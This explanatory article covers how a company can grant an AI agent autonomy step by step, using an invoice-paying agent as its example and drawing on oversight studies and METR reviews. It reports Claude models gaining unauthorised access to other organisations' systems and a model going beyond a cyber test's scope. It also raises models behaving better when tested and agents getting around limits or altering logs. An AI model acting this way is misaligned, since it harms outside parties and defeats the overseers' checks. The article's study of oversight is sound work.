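Feng and colleagues suggest level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 for jobs with many low-stakes decisions. They think level 5 may be justified in a closed environment, or where a person's involvement makes the result worse. One agent's job can include all these kinds of work, so a single level for the whole agent will be too strict for some actions and too loose for others.

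The company should consider whether it can undo the action, how much harm a mistake could do, and how many records or people the action affects. For the invoice agent and the supplier list, the grades might look like this.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | What a mistake could do | Clerk's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a purchase order | Nothing to undo | Very little | Observer |
| Mark one supplier inactive | Yes, in seconds | Delay one payment | Observer |
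| Mark 200 suppliers inactive at once | Yes, but other work may already depend on it | Delay many payments | Approver |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Only until the next payment leaves | Send every later payment to a fraudster | Approver |

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) similarly recommends checkpoints before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, and where an action affects people other than the one who delegated it. A checkpoint that comes after a payment has been sent "records consent too late".

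Such a rule need not produce many prompts. For a February 2026 study, Anthropic used a model to classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, and the model classified only 0.8 percent as irreversible. It relied on the context of each call, however, and could not always tell whether a backup existed.

The agent still matters, because one that often confuses suppliers needs closer supervision on every row of the table. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' own agents into risk tiers, uses the same five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. But a higher level does not always mean more risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that first needs a single click of approval. If the user will click anyway, the two are about equally risky.

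### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's study also looked at how people change as they get used to Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions rose too, from 5 percent of turns among people with around ten sessions to around 9 percent among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

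Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The figures fit this explanation but do not show that experienced users supervise better.

Refusing a prompt is also an intervention. If a new user answered five prompts in a turn and had a 3 percent chance of refusing each, as in Anthropic's later figures, they would refuse at least one in 14 percent of turns. New users may therefore intervene more often overall, even though they interrupt less.

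Users interrupted agents for many reasons. In 32 percent of cases, they wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users had the same mix of reasons, they stopped the agent to correct or inform it in only about three turns out of 100.

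Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that its default settings pushed new users towards manual approval. The experienced group was also unusual. The study included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study was published in February averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had probably left before reaching that point. Because the two trends are averages over groups, the people who turned off approvals may not be the ones who interrupted more.

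By contrast, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Since a better agent needs fewer corrections, a more direct test of oversight would be to plant the same faults in the work of new and experienced users and count how many each group catches before they cause harm.

Experienced users have probably changed how they supervise rather than stopped. This style of supervision is easier in software than in most other work, because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. An automated reviewer is now the default in Claude Code, so a repeat of the study would compare different habits from those in the original.

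### When the agent stops to ask

The agent also limited its own autonomy. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 percent of stops. Another 13 percent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11 percent were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

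These questions are useful, but the agent that marked the landlord as inactive had no doubts, so it would not have asked. Anthropic also warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. So a company should not let an agent's questions replace required approvals.

### The case for earned autonomy

Companies usually give new employees small responsibilities and add more as they prove reliable. The Singapore principles support the same policy for agents. It saves people's attention for work that still needs them, and it relies on evidence from the company's own tasks, which is more relevant than a score on a public benchmark.

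Feng and colleagues propose a more formal test. Evaluators run the agent without help, then add more human involvement in each round until its success rate reaches a set threshold. This shows the least help the agent needs to reach that threshold. With a threshold of 90 percent, however, an agent could pass no matter what it did in the other 10 percent of runs, so a company also needs to know how bad the failures are.

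Safety evaluators use track records for much larger questions. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues from experience with earlier models that the newer ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A good record is evidence in both cases, but its strength depends on how long the record is and what has changed since.

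### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose an agent completes 300 runs without a serious failure. If its true rate of serious failure were 1 percent, the chance of such a record would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 4.9 percent. A higher rate would make the record less likely. The company can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 1 percent.

After *n* clean runs, the limit is the failure rate *p* that satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. This rate is about 3 divided by *n*.

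| Runs without a serious failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 runs at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The invoice agent makes 300 payments a day, so it could meet the requirement in the first row in a single day. It would reach 10,000 payments in about 33 working days, and a 1 percent limit would allow up to 100 serious failures among them. The limit is an upper bound, so the true number might be zero, but a record of 300 payments is too short to rule out 100. If one of those payments failed, the agent would need about 470 runs in total, instead of 300, to support the same limit.

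The calculation treats the runs as independent. If the 300 invoices came from 30 suppliers, and the agent always handled a given supplier either correctly or incorrectly, the company would have only 30 independent observations, and the limit would be about 9.5 percent.

For an agent's record to be a good guide, its future work also has to resemble its past work. A record from one ordinary day doesn't include a year-end rush and may not include any attempted fraud. Attackers look for the invoices an agent gets wrong, so even a long record with honest suppliers is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a dishonest one.

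Somebody must also notice every serious failure. If the company finds only half of them, the limit doubles to about 2 percent. Even a model's developer can miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth case turned up there later. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

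Choosing the best of several agents can also make the calculation misleading. If a company tests ten agents on 300 runs each, and every agent fails 1 percent of the time, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will finish without a failure. The company may then choose that agent for its perfect record, even though it is no more reliable than the others.

The easiest mistake is to credit the agent with its supervisor's work. If the clerk refused six bad payments among the 300, no bad payment went out, but the agent on its own would have failed 2 percent of the time. The company should count the errors in what the agent proposed, before anyone corrected them.

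A smaller limit on each payment can reduce the worst-case loss as much as a longer record of error-free runs. If the agent may pay up to €5,000 without approval, 100 wrong payments could cost €500,000. A limit of €500 cuts that to €50,000. The company can lower the limit today, while getting the same reduction from the record would take ten times as many error-free runs.

### When supervision or the model changes

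An agent's record under close supervision may not predict how it will behave with more freedom. It will meet situations that a person used to handle, and its mistakes will continue for longer before anyone stops them. It may also behave better when it thinks somebody is testing it. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in the March review was that such awareness might have weakened the alignment tests.

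The incident that led the UK AI Security Institute to pause its riskiest cyber tests shows how much the setting can matter. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. A good record with safeguards on is therefore weak evidence about how the same model will behave with them off. The result does not show that the model would go out of scope as often in office tasks, or that it misbehaved because nobody was watching.

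Shi and DiFranzo describe a "reduced-supervision paradox" in accountability. An agent becomes more useful as people inspect fewer of its steps, but the company then depends more on the software and procedures that replace their inspection. Shi and DiFranzo looked for such software and procedures in 63 public sources, including research papers and technical documentation. Control over the agent's tools was clearly visible in 40 sources, and monitoring records in 37. Only six made clear where a person or a policy could stop the agent, two covered recovery, and one covered how people could challenge what the agent had done.

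The researchers chose sources with plenty of technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and developers may have controls they do not describe publicly. Still, a company that wants to give an agent more freedom should ask the developer about stopping and repair, since public documents may well omit them.

The old record becomes even weaker evidence when the agent gets a new model. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy an agent may have, and that the developer renew the certificate whenever the model, tools or environment changes. A minor update could get a quicker review. The old record still has some value, because successive models from one developer often have much in common. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and a company cannot tell from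 the version number whether they have.

### METR's review and the limits of reassurance

As of July 2026, the *Risk Report* rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models as low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company's February rating was "very low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made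 them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but removed nothing.

People usually give an agent more autonomy as it becomes more capable. METR's reasoning suggests that capability alone is a risky basis for doing so, because each gain in capability also weakens METR's main reason for thinking the risk was low. METR (2025) had relied partly on limited capabilities in its earlier review of Claude Opus 4, so this reassurance has needed renewing for more than a year.

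It may not last much longer. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities models need for AI R&D are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. That month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

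The reviews concern catastrophes, so they give an accounts department little reassurance, because an agent far too weak to cause a catastrophe can still pay €12,000 to a fraudster.

### Raising, holding or withdrawing autonomy

A company can decide on one type of action at a time, in this order:

1. Define the action narrowly, including the largest amount or number of records it can affect.
2. Consider the worst single failure. If the company could not accept it, keep the approval, or make the action smaller or reversible before going further.
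3. Choose a tolerable failure rate and divide three by it to find how many clean runs the agent needs.
4. Collect the record while a person still decides. Count every bad proposal, include planted errors, and use varied cases.
5. If the record is good enough, raise autonomy by one level for part of the work, and keep checking a random sample.

| Decision | When to make it |
|---|---|
| Raise | The record is long enough and comes from the current model, tools and access, and someone can still notice a failure and stop the agent |
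| Hold | The record is short or too uniform, a minor failure remains unexplained, or nobody has time to check the sample |
| Withdraw | A serious failure occurs, the agent gets around a limit or alters a log, the model or its access changes substantially, or the stop control fails a test |

The clerk should be able to withdraw the agent's autonomy without waiting for anyone's approval or an investigation. The finance director decides when to restore it, and raising it can wait for evidence.

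Suppose the director wants to raise the approval threshold for known suppliers from €5,000 to €10,000, which would affect ten payments a day. If the director can tolerate one wrong payment in 1,000, the agent would have to make 3,000 proposals without an error to show that it meets that standard. That would take 300 working days, and the developer will probably have replaced the model by then. Testing the agent on old invoices would be faster but would leave out new kinds of fraud. The director should keep the threshold at €5,000, because the ten approvals take the clerk only half an hour a day, at three minutes each.

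Suppose the developer replaces the model. The director temporarily lowers the threshold to €500 and has the new model process last month's 6,300 invoices without paying them. The clerk checks every result that differs from what the company actually paid, and a sample of those that match, in case both models made the same mistake. Meanwhile, more payments need approval than the clerk has time to review, so the director has to decide beforehand which suppliers can wait and who will help. Otherwise the clerk will approve the backlog without reading it.
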